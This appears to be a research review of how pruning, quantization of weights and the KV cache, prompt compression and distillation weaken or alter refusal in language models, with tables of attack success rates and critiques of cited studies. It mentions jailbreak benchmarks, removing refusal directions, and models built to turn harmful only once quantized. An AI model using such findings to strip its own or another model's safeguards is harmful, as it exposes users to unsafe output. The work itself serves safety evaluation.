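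Other percentage reductions are based on very few replies. Under the sampling attack with the wrapper, the magnitude-pruned Llama-2 had an ASR of 1.0%, or 5 of 500 replies, so a 40% reduction is two replies. For plain requests to Llama-3, the paper reports reductions of 18.4% and 33.3% from starting rates of 1% and 4%. With 100 prompts and one reply each, those reductions would be 0.18 and 1.33 prompts, which aren't whole numbers, so the number of replies or the starting rates must differ from those described.

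The pattern across tests still suggests that AIRD has some effect, which is indirect evidence that the original direction continues to influence refusal after pruning. A random direction of the same length would be a useful control. In the first example, the repaired Llama-2 complied with fewer plain requests than the unpruned model (10 against 16), so AIRD may be making the model more likely to refuse in general instead of restoring what pruning removed. Applying AIRD to the unpruned model would help test this.

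Accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most two points, but those tests wouldn't reveal over-refusal. The repair also turns zeros back into nonzero weights in one layer, which slightly reduces the compression.

### Protecting refusal while pruning

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) adapts pruning to each input instead of repairing the model afterwards. The method runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead and compares the activations with stored averages from harmful and benign prompts. If they are closer to the harmful average, it keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts and removes others. With 30% of channels pruned, Llama-2 7B Chat refused 57% of prompts from a jailbreak collection, compared with 38% when the same method did not protect those channels and 32% under random pruning.

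The model also became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, with accuracy rising from 62% to 74%, so the method didn't just make it refuse more prompts of every kind. Some other figures differ between the paper's text and its table, but the new method does better in both. Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include those that produce refusal. Some of these channels may only represent the prompt's topic, and the experiment doesn't separate them from the ones that produce refusal.

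*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restores weights in pruned vision-language models. It masks each attention head and selects those whose removal most changes the output on malicious instructions. Within these heads, it restores pruned neurons that score high for safety and are important enough to general ability. Like the Ships score, the head selection ignores the direction of the change.

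*Mask2Shield* (2026) instead trains a model in advance to keep refusing when someone deletes the neurons most associated with refusal. After the researchers recomputed the refusal scores for the trained model and deleted the top 5% of MLP dimensions, it gave harmful replies to 18 of 313 requests. But a judge model considered only 213 of the 313 replies valid, so damage to the model may partly explain the low number of harmful replies. When they deleted the top 10%, none of the replies was valid, so the attack success rate no longer measured refusal.

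## What happens to refusal when weights or the cache are quantized?

Quantization keeps every head and layer and barely changes the refusal direction. In the quantized Llama models that Chhabra and Khalili examined, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. Yet some quantized models refuse much less than their originals, and others refuse more. Treating rounding error as a vector helps explain how behavior can change while the direction stays nearly the same.

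### Rounding error as a vector

Rounding a weight matrix W adds an error matrix E to it. For an input x, the output changes from Wx to Wx + Ex, so the activation moves by e = Ex. The component of this movement along the refusal direction r̂ is r̂·e.

Rounding a model's weights can make it more likely to refuse one request and less likely to refuse another. Suppose a matrix has the rows (0.37, 0.52) and (0.18, 0.44), and rounding to steps of 0.1 turns them into (0.4, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4). The rounding error E has the rows (0.03, −0.02) and (0.02, −0.04). If a prompt produces the input (10, 5), the error changes the output by (0.2, 0). With the refusal direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), this moves the output 0.12 towards refusal. If another prompt produces the input (5, 10), the output changes by (−0.05, −0.3), which moves it 0.27 away from refusal.

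In 4,096 dimensions, a random error typically has only about 1.6% (1/√4096) of its length along the refusal direction r̂. The model should therefore still refuse requests that it refused by a wide margin before quantization, but it may stop refusing borderline ones.

Such a push can leave the measured refusal direction unchanged. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 3), the harmless mean is (1, −1), and rounding moves both by (−0.3, −0.4). Their difference is still (3, 4), so the cosine similarity with the original direction is exactly 1. But the harmful mean's projection onto r̂ falls from 4.8 to 4.3. If the model refuses only above 4.5, it will now comply with a typical harmful request.

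### Audits that disagree

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Most of the builds used GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. A GGUF label such as Q4_K_M indicates roughly how many bits each weight takes. The other builds used AWQ or GPTQ, which use calibration text to choose 4-bit values. The table's third column gives the largest change in refusal, in either direction, that a judge model found in any build of that format. The last column gives the number of builds that failed the study's safety checks.

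| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal (points) | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

AWQ and GPTQ damaged refusal far more than Q4_K_M, although all three use about 4 bits. The damage often didn't show up in ordinary quality scores. In nine builds, what the paper calls direct refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points of direct refusal while its BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference, rose by 8.5 points.

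The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart, so the small changes for that format hold only when the judge labels the replies. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and using its labels didn't change which builds counted as dangerous.

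Kadadekar also measured the refusal direction in the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was above 0.97 in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals, and this measure didn't separate dangerous builds from the others. This is strong evidence against using the direction's angle as a safety check. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of both safe and dangerous builds.

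The size of the AWQ and GPTQ losses is uncertain because Kadadekar added these builds to earlier GGUF evaluations. If the two groups ran in different software, a difference in chat template could account for part of the gap. Chhabra and Khalili's results with pruned Llama-2 show how much a missing chat wrapper can matter.

Other audits reach different conclusions. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that Prasad and Pal (2026) found little change at 4 bits in some models and more refusal in others. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently safest. A later paper on cache quantization credits a 66-variant audit to Chen and colleagues (2025) instead and says it found safety consistently degraded. Kaya also cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) in which attackers built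 models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, so rounding error can change behavior a great deal when a model is designed for it.

### Is it the rounding, or any disturbance of that size?

The audits might disagree because each model responds differently to any disturbance of its weights, or because the particular pattern of rounding errors matters. Kaya tried to separate these explanations with two tests on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. One measured how often a model continued a harmful reply that had already begun. The other used jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and let the model start its own reply.

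Kaya first checked how much the results vary when quantization barely changes the model. An 8-bit version gave almost the same probabilities as the 16-bit original on reference text, but in the test with a reply already begun, the judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so each model's overall rate stayed within 1.2 points of the original. Because a few changed replies are poor evidence that quantization weakens refusal, Kaya compares overall rates.

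Default 4-bit quantization made one of the three models comply less often and another comply more often. Llama complied with 45.0% of 400 new jailbreak prompts before quantization and 34.8% after, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies for 18.0% of 562 requests before quantization and 24.2% after. Each of these two models shifted in only one of the two tests, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either.

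Llama refused plain safe requests from XSTest about as often as before, but its refusal rate for harmless requests written like jailbreaks rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. This comparison wasn't planned in advance and its p-value of 0.017 is uncorrected, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

For Qwen2.5-3B, human labels gave a shift of 19.4 points, compared with 6.2 from the judge's labels. The judge tended to miss replies that began to comply and were then cut off at the 128-token limit. But the larger figure is imprecise, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya, who did all the labeling, checked every pair of replies on which the judge's labels differed, and these pairs contribute only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The rest comes from samples of 25 pairs. In the largest group, where the judge had called neither reply harmful, each labeled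 pair stood for almost 16 requests, or 2.8 points. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size is uncertain because a handful of labels accounts for most of the difference between 6.2 and 19.4.

To test whether the pattern of errors matters, Kaya built models with other errors of the same size. In one, Kaya reversed the sign of every rounding error, so that a weight rounded up by 0.03 went down by 0.03. In three others, Kaya shuffled the errors within groups of 64 weights, and in three more, replaced them with Gaussian noise. Kaya also built versions with the real errors halved or doubled. The table shows changes from the original in percentage points, with the three shuffled versions and the three Gaussian versions averaged separately.

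| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Errors shuffled | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Gaussian noise | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Errors halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Errors doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
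| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The six random disturbances produced average shifts of +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, and both intervals include zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the estimated shift, and increasing them made it larger. Kaya concludes that the shifts come from the specific rounding errors rather than from a general tendency of each model to shift in one direction when disturbed.

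Random errors can shift refusal even though their average effect is near zero. Individual random versions of Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real 4-bit version is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. Kaya's intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors, and six draws give only a rough idea of the range. The Llama result is therefore compatible with a simpler explanation, that any disturbance this large can move refusal up or down depending on the particular errors. Qwen's shift stands out more clearly from its random versions.

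Either account would explain why audits disagree. Each quantizer produces its own errors, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. Q4_K_M and another 4-bit format both take up 5.00 bits per weight once scale factors are included, but the other format raised Qwen's harmful continuations by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M caused no significant shift. Direct refusal fell by 22.7 points in Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B and by 20.9 points in the GPTQ version. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ left compliance with jailbreaks almost unchanged and GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points. The prompts differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but a format's name is clearly a poor predictor of its effect on refusal.

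General measures of damage don't predict the shifts either. Even with its quantization errors halved, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, but its average negative log-probability on reference text rose by only 0.005 per token, probably too little to show up in a routine check. Kaya recommends using 8-bit weights where memory allows, and otherwise testing each 4-bit build against its own original.

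### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya also measured how far each version shifted activations along the original model's refusal direction at the point where the reply is generated. In Qwen2.5-3B, the default 4-bit version shifted them by −0.80, away from refusal, and reversing the errors shifted them by +0.13. In Llama, the corresponding shifts were +0.13 and −0.13. All four signs are consistent with the changes in behavior.

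However, activations moved by similar amounts in versions whose behavior hadn't changed significantly. They moved by −0.66 in a Gaussian version of Qwen and by −0.61 in the MXFP4 version, and neither version became significantly more likely to continue harmful replies. On the jailbreak prompts, activations in the default 4-bit version of Qwen moved by −1.42, but compliance didn't change significantly. Doubling Llama's errors caused the largest drop in compliance but moved activations away from refusal. Across 15 versions of Qwen, the correlation between movement and compliance wasn't significant.

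The projection covers one direction at one layer, while rounding disturbs the whole network. Other refusal directions may also change, as may the components that turn the refusal signal into words. A small shift in the projection may also matter only for requests near the boundary between refusing and complying. Kaya's measurements don't distinguish these possibilities, and they don't justify using the projection instead of testing replies.

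### Quantizing the cache

Serving software can also quantize the KV cache, which takes up more memory as conversations get longer. This rounds the keys and values that attention heads read but leaves the weights at full precision. Only attention heads carry information from the request to the end of the prompt, so errors in the cache could disrupt refusal.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested how quantizing the cache affects refusal in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Its main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose by only 3%. An operator who monitored only perplexity would probably miss the lost refusals.

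The measure counts refusals lost but not refusals gained. In Kaya's 8-bit versions, labels changed in both directions with little effect on the overall rate, so Mistral's net loss may be smaller than 15.2%. However, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals of plain AdvBench requests in a simulation of an 8-bit cache with evenly spaced quantization levels.

The number of bits at which refusal fails differs greatly between models. Qwen2.5-7B failed at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2. Qwen also lost general ability at 6 bits. Its perplexity rose to 1,803 times the original and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, so some of its lost refusals may be gibberish that the judge counted as compliance. Mistral's result is better evidence that a compressed cache can remove refusals while leaving general ability largely intact.

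Storing the cache in 8 bits can still reduce refusals. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with an 8-bit floating-point format called fp8_e5m2, and 7.1% with the more precise fp8_e4m3. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range of values, which leaves fewer for precision. Kaya recommends 8 bits for weights, but that recommendation doesn't carry over to the cache.

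In eight of the nine models that Xu and colleagues studied most closely, quantizing only the keys did 76% to 102% as much damage as quantizing both keys and values. Keys determine how much attention a head pays to each earlier token. The result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that flattening attention broke refusal in Llama-2 far more often than silencing heads did.

### Outlier channels

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to outlier channels. A channel is one coordinate of the key or value vectors, and a few channels have a much wider range than the rest. Per-tensor quantization uses one step size for a whole layer, so the widest channel determines the step size for every channel. If that channel has a range of 70, three bits divide it into seven steps of 10.

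Suppose another channel is 4 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. With a step of 10, both values round to 0 and can no longer be distinguished. Per-channel quantization gives each channel its own step. If this channel ranges from 0 to 7, its step is 1 and both values are preserved exactly. Group-64 quantization, an intermediate option, uses one step for each group of 64 neighboring channels, so an outlier can reduce precision only within its own group.

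To find out whether finer steps would help a given model, Xu and colleagues quantize one layer at a time and pick the layer where this destroys the most refusals. They then compare the two methods in that layer:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with per-channel steps) / (refusals lost with a per-tensor step)

Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) is the share of the refusal loss that is avoided when each channel has its own quantization step instead of sharing one across the tensor. In Mistral's layer 3, a shared step loses 34.2% of refusals and the PCR is 76.9%, so per-channel steps lose about 7.9%. A high PCR suggests that the information needed for refusal lies in ordinary channels and that outliers make the shared step too coarse to preserve it. A low PCR would suggest that the information lies in the outlier channels themselves, where per-channel steps make little difference.

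A formula for the average squared rounding error shows why:

PCR(error) = 1 − (mean squared range of the safety channels) / (squared range of the widest channel)

If the safety channels have a range of 7 and the widest channel has a range of 70, the formula gives 1 − 49/4,900, or 0.99. If the safety channels have a range of 63, it gives 0.19. The formula is based on rounding error, whereas the PCR used in practice is based on the number of refusals lost. The two should rise and fall together only if larger rounding errors consistently lead to more lost refusals.

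Some PCR values appear to be based on small counts. Mistral's percentages are consistent with losing 13 of 38 refusals with a per-tensor step and three with per-channel steps. Gemma-2-9B has a PCR of 100%, but its per-tensor loss of 5.4% is consistent with losing only three of 56 refusals. Xu and colleagues recommend using more prompts when a model loses few refusals.

Besides PCR, the diagnosis counts how many layers are sensitive on their own, because repairing one layer won't help much if the damage accumulates over many. Yi-1.5-9B has 48 layers, and quantizing any one of 33 of them eliminates more than 10% of refusals.

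### How well the repairs work

The repairs either keep the cache of certain layers at 16 bits or use a separate quantization step size for each group of 64 values. The table lists AdvBench results at a bit width chosen for each model.

| Model | Bits | PCR (%) | Repair | Refusals lost before (%) | Refusals lost after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 54.5 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 |
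| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 100 | Group-64 | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 75.0 | Group-64 | 46.2 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 87.5 | Group-64 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 55.6 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 50.0 | Group-64 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 88.9 | Group-64 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 76.9 | Group-64 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 70.0 | Group-64 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

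The claimed recovery of up to 97% comes from the best cases, Qwen and Gemma. Mistral-7B, the main example of a loss that does not show up in perplexity, recovered only 52%. Group-64 adds about 3% to the memory of the compressed cache, while Phi's repair adds 47%, which cancels much of the memory saved by compression.

The wrong repair can leave most refusals lost. Qwen still lost 88.2% of its refusals with group-64 alone, and Gemma still lost 79.2% with its first two layers kept at 16 bits. Using the diagnosis to choose a repair also worked for OLMo-2 7B, which comes from a family outside the main study and recovered 97.2%.

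The evidence for the theory behind the diagnosis is weaker. None of the eleven models has a PCR below 50%, so the study has no clear example of refusal stored in outlier channels. The listed repairs also don't always follow the paper's rules. Under those rules, a model with a moderate PCR should get one layer at 16 bits and group-64 elsewhere, and a model with a high PCR but many sensitive layers should also get a combination. But the paper lists group-64 alone for Yi, which has a moderate PCR, and for Mistral-7B, which has 12 sensitive layers. The measurements seem useful for narrowing the options, but an operator would still have to try several repairs and count refusals.

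Xu and colleagues also argue that the parts of activation space that carry refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the space as a whole. Their derivation assumes that refusal directions carry far less than average signal strength, which they support in the main text by noting that it would explain the observed gap between refusal and perplexity. In a more direct test, the rounding error at the most sensitive layer extended 8.2 times further along the refusal direction in a model with a low PCR than in one with a high PCR. Part of this ratio could come from a larger total error, since an error four times as long and pointing the same way would extend four times as far along r̂. Showing that rounding disproportionately affects the refusal direction would require dividing each projection by the length of the total error and comparing the result with that for a random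 direction.

### One direction or many layers?

The 2026 ICML program lists two other versions of this work. Both cover the same eleven models and report the same main result for Mistral, so they aren't independent confirmation. One of them, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization: A 35-Minute Audit for Quantized LLM Deployments* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou), focuses on practical use.

The other version, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, proposes more broadly that models lie on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal, and that single-direction and multi-direction accounts of refusal describe the two ends. Qwen2.5-7B would be near the concentrated end, since quantizing layer 0 alone destroys 68.8% of its refusals, and Yi-1.5-9B would be near the distributed end.

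The spectrum reasonably describes how sensitivity varies across layers, but counting sensitive layers doesn't settle whether refusal has one direction or several. That dispute concerns dimensions within the activation space, and a single direction can pass through many layers, while one layer can contain several independent directions. Layer 0 may be so important in Qwen because damage there disrupts every later layer, not because it stores refusal.

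The same version attributes a model's place on the spectrum to post-training rather than architecture. To test that, researchers would have to give one base model several kinds of post-training and then quantize the cache of each resulting model. Nguyen and colleagues' trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen would suit this experiment because they show that training can change where refusal components lie.

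### Including alignment in the quantization

Ordinary quantizers that use calibration text are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs on that text. Alignment-aware quantization, which Wee and colleagues proposed in November 2025, adds a contrastive loss that keeps the quantized model close to the aligned one. A contrastive loss also pushes the quantized model away from a second model, and the natural choice for that is the base model before refusal training.

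A contrastive loss can distinguish between quantized models that are equally far from the aligned model. Suppose that after a harmful request, the aligned model starts its reply with "I" 80% of the time and the base model 20% of the time. One way of rounding the weights gives 70% and another gives 90%. Both are 10 points from the aligned model, so a loss based only on that distance is the same for both. A contrastive loss is lower for 90% because it is further from the base model. Rewarding that difference could increase over-refusal if the loss also applied to harmless requests.

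Q-resafe, by Chen and colleagues, instead patches the safety of a quantized model. Kadadekar tested neither approach but argues that researchers should judge such methods by direct safety tests, because quality scores missed the largest losses in that audit. Kaya's results suggest that researchers should also compare a treated 4-bit build with several other builds of the same size, because its lower compliance may come only from a different set of rounding errors.

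### Compressed prompts

Some systems compress the prompt itself, replacing a long text with a shorter internal representation. Nguyen and Lin (2026) found in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* that this can preserve the text's meaning but change the model's behavior. Compression weakened activation along the refusal direction across model families and compression designs.

Here, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiments with adversarial suffixes, the input fails to activate a direction that the model still has. Nguyen and Lin's remedy, Memory Steering, changes the compressed representation while the model is running and brings refusal rates back to nearly their original level without retraining. This recovery suggests that the rest of the refusal mechanism still works. Testing the model on harmless requests would help show whether Memory Steering restores its ability to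 tell them from harmful ones or only makes it refuse more often.

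## What happens to refusal when a student is distilled from a teacher?

Pruning and quantization alter the weights of a model that already refuses. A distilled student has its own weights, so the effect on refusal depends on whether the student could refuse before distillation. A chat model already can, and distillation may damage that ability, while a base model has to learn refusal from the teacher. Most published experiments use students that already refuse to some extent, even when the aim is to improve their refusal.

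### Distilling on harmless data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied students that could already refuse. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B, using the instruction-tuned version of every model. The training data came from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions with reference answers. One asks which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The loss has two terms:

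L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the student gives to each token of the reference answer. L_KD is the usual KL divergence between teacher and student. With α = 0.5, the two terms have equal weight. For example, if the student gives a reference token a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69, and if the KL divergence at that token is 0.25, the loss is 0.47. Because the data are benign, the loss doesn't penalize a student for forgetting how to refuse a harmful request.

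The researchers trained two versions of each student, one on data in the model's own chat template and one on data in a plain-text frame without the template's special markers. They tested both versions with the chat template because deployed models use it. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and on HarmBench. The last two columns describe the student's refusal direction.

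| Student | Training | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Cosine with original | Projection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 26.7 | 12.2 | 1 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3B | Chat template | 30.9 | 39.8 | 0.75 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3B | Plain text | 27.4 | 29.8 | 0.97 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 16.0 | 11.6 | 1 | 368.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Chat template | 51.4 | 19.6 | 0.53 | 175.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Plain text | 19.2 | 14.3 | 0.99 | 355.8 |
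| Qwen 3B | None | 36.3 | 17.7 | 1 | 118.5 |
| Qwen 3B | Chat template | 41.0 | 30.8 | 0.54 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 3B | Plain text | 34.9 | 17.8 | 0.99 | 110.7 |

Training with the chat template made all three students comply more on both benchmarks. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose the most, by 35.3 points. After plain-text training, only Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose by more than about 3 points.

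### How far the direction moved

The cosine compares the student's refusal direction after distillation with its own direction beforehand, so the teacher's direction plays no part in it. The projection gap measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the direction. It is the average projection of the harmful prompts minus the average projection of the harmless ones. Budathoki and colleagues define each model's direction as the difference in means, d, scaled to length 1, so their formula simplifies:

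gap = d · (d / |d|) = |d|

The gap is therefore the length of the difference in means, which the cosine doesn't measure. Multiplying the gap by the cosine gives the separation that remains along the original direction, provided both figures come from the same layer. By that calculation, chat-template training left Gemma with 25% of its original separation, Qwen with 38% and Llama with 68%. Plain-text training left all three with at least 92%.

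These percentages do not reliably predict how much refusal each model lost. After chat-template training, Llama kept the most separation but had the largest rise on HarmBench (27.6 points), while Gemma kept the least and had the smallest rise (8.0 points). On SORRY-Bench, Gemma lost the most refusal, but Llama and Qwen lost similar amounts despite their different geometry.

The measurement may also exaggerate the movement, because the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the same dataset as the training data. Training on Dolly is likely to change a student's activations on Dolly prompts in particular. Suppose it moves the harmless mean from (1, −1) to (4, −1) and leaves the harmful mean at (4, 3). The difference in means changes from (3, 4) to (0, 4), so the cosine with the original falls to 0.8 and the gap from 5 to 4, even though activations on harmful prompts haven't changed. This effect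 should be strongest after chat-template training, because the Dolly prompts are then measured in the same format used for training. Harmless prompts from another source would give a fairer comparison.

A small test on 40 SORRY-Bench requests suggests that the new directions still control refusal. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the direction they had computed for the chat-trained student, ASR rose from 25.0% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20.0% to 55.0% in Qwen. In Llama it fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of the 40 replies were repetitive or off-topic, which the judge counted as safe. Adding the original direction to the students trained on plain text, in which it had barely moved, lowered ASR to between 0% and 5%. Like Chhabra and Khalili in their study of pruned models, Budathoki and colleagues didn't remove the original direction from the models in which it had moved, so its role there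 is untested.

### An intact direction and more harmful replies

The Llama student trained on plain text kept its refusal direction (cosine 0.97), and its projection gap rose slightly. But its attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 29.8%. Kadadekar's quantized builds showed a similar mismatch.

The researchers computed the direction from SORRY-Bench requests, and this student's attack success rate on that benchmark rose by only 0.6 points. The direction and the behavior are therefore consistent on SORRY-Bench, so the mismatch is narrower than it looks. The additional compliance on HarmBench may involve other refusal directions, or components that respond to the direction.

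The rise on HarmBench also didn't recur in similar training runs. The plain-text Llama student scored 12.6% when trained with the reverse form of the KL divergence and 12.5% with both forms combined. The score was 11.4% when only the teacher received the chat template. These results give little reason to expect the same rise in every student trained on plain text.

### Less damage, or less learning?

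Budathoki and colleagues suggest training students without the chat template and deploying them with it, but some of their other results make this look less safe. On SORRY-Bench in the plain-text format, the students trained on plain text had a higher ASR than the originals by 15.5 points in Llama, 21.1 in Gemma and 12.7 in Qwen. Much of the damage may therefore appear mainly in the training format, which tests with the chat template don't cover and which anyone who downloads the weights can use.

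Plain-text training also taught the students less than chat-template training. Gemma's average score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to 23.6 after plain-text training and to 30.2 after chat-template training. This might explain the retained refusals, since a student whose behavior in the chat format has barely changed would be expected to keep refusing there. The paper rejects this explanation because the plain-text Llama student had a lower ROUGE-L score than a Llama fine-tuned with the chat template but a higher ASR on HarmBench. That argument depends on the 29.8% figure, which similar runs didn't reproduce. Mixing the two formats equally didn't avoid the trade-off between learning and refusal. Gemma's ROUGE-L score reached 29.6, but its ASR on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%.

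The teacher may not have caused much of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly with the chat template, with no teacher, brought ASR on SORRY-Bench to 53.2% in Gemma and 41.7% in Qwen, slightly above the figures for distillation. Some of the other fine-tuning results are hard to use because they seem to mix fractions with percentages. The paper lists Llama's ASR on JailbreakBench as 0.07 after fine-tuning with the chat template and treats this as a fall of 7.18 points from 7.25%. If 0.07 means 7%, the ASR barely changed. Gemma's SORRY-Bench result after plain-text fine-tuning is also inconsistent, at 28.71% in two tables and 17.80% in another.

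The format of the teacher's prompts mattered too. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench was 51.4% when both teacher and student used the chat template, 18.3% when only the student did, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The paper concludes that the student's template is the main cause. But fine-tuning without a teacher did as much damage as distillation with matched templates, so adding a teacher with a mismatched template seems to have prevented most of that damage. The conflicting signals may have kept the student from learning much. ROUGE-L scores for the mismatched students would help test this.

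### Teaching refusal through a teacher's replies

In response-based distillation, the student learns from the teacher's text, without access to the teacher's probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used it to transfer refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. They fine-tuned three chat models on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages, then tested these students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 unsafe prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. On this test, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of prompts. The table gives the same measure for the students.

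| Student | Before (%) | Trained on all replies (%) | Trained on simple refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on a safer model's replies made Gemma much less safe, raising its rate of unsafe responses by 16.6 points. The rate averaged 19.7% across runs with different random seeds, so the rise wasn't an accident of one run. Qwen's smaller rise was also statistically significant, but Llama's wasn't. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a small set of added ones gave a similar rate, 19.8%, so the parameter-efficient method is unlikely to be the cause.

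Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the kinds of replies o1-mini gave. A judge model classified 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or a risky role-play. Each boundary reply may be safe, but a student could learn from them to engage with sensitive prompts without learning where the teacher stops. Training on simple refusals alone lowered the rate of unsafe replies below the starting level in Llama and Qwen, and more than halved the rise in unsafe replies in Gemma.

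The filtered dataset was also smaller, so some of the improvement could come from less training. A random subset of the same size would control for that. MultiJail contains only unsafe prompts, so it can't detect over-refusal. Filtering didn't restore mathematical ability. Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the replies and to 61.5% after training on the simple refusals.

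Training a student on its teacher's probabilities may not help preserve safety. Zhang and colleagues cite *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, which found that learning from probabilities damaged students' safety more than learning from text.

A student can't learn to refuse from a teacher's replies if none of them are refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained Llama-3 8B on 25,000 answers that a medical model had given to ordinary medical questions. The student gave unsafe replies to 86% of harmful medical prompts, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for Llama-3 8B before this training. Because the student was less safe than its teacher, imitation can't be the whole explanation. The test used only 50 handwritten prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the 40-point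 increase over the original model is large.

### Students of reasoning teachers

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are the most widely studied students of a reasoning teacher. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how their developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, including written-out reasoning. The developers reported that this produced better small models than direct reinforcement learning did.

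The gain in reasoning came with worse refusal. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same family. In the distilled models, the safety score, which is 100% minus the attack success rate, fell from 80% to 20%, while refusals of harmless questions about whether an action is wrong rose from 0.5% to 32.0%. Because these changes push the overall refusal rate in opposite directions, averaging it over all prompts could hide much of the change.

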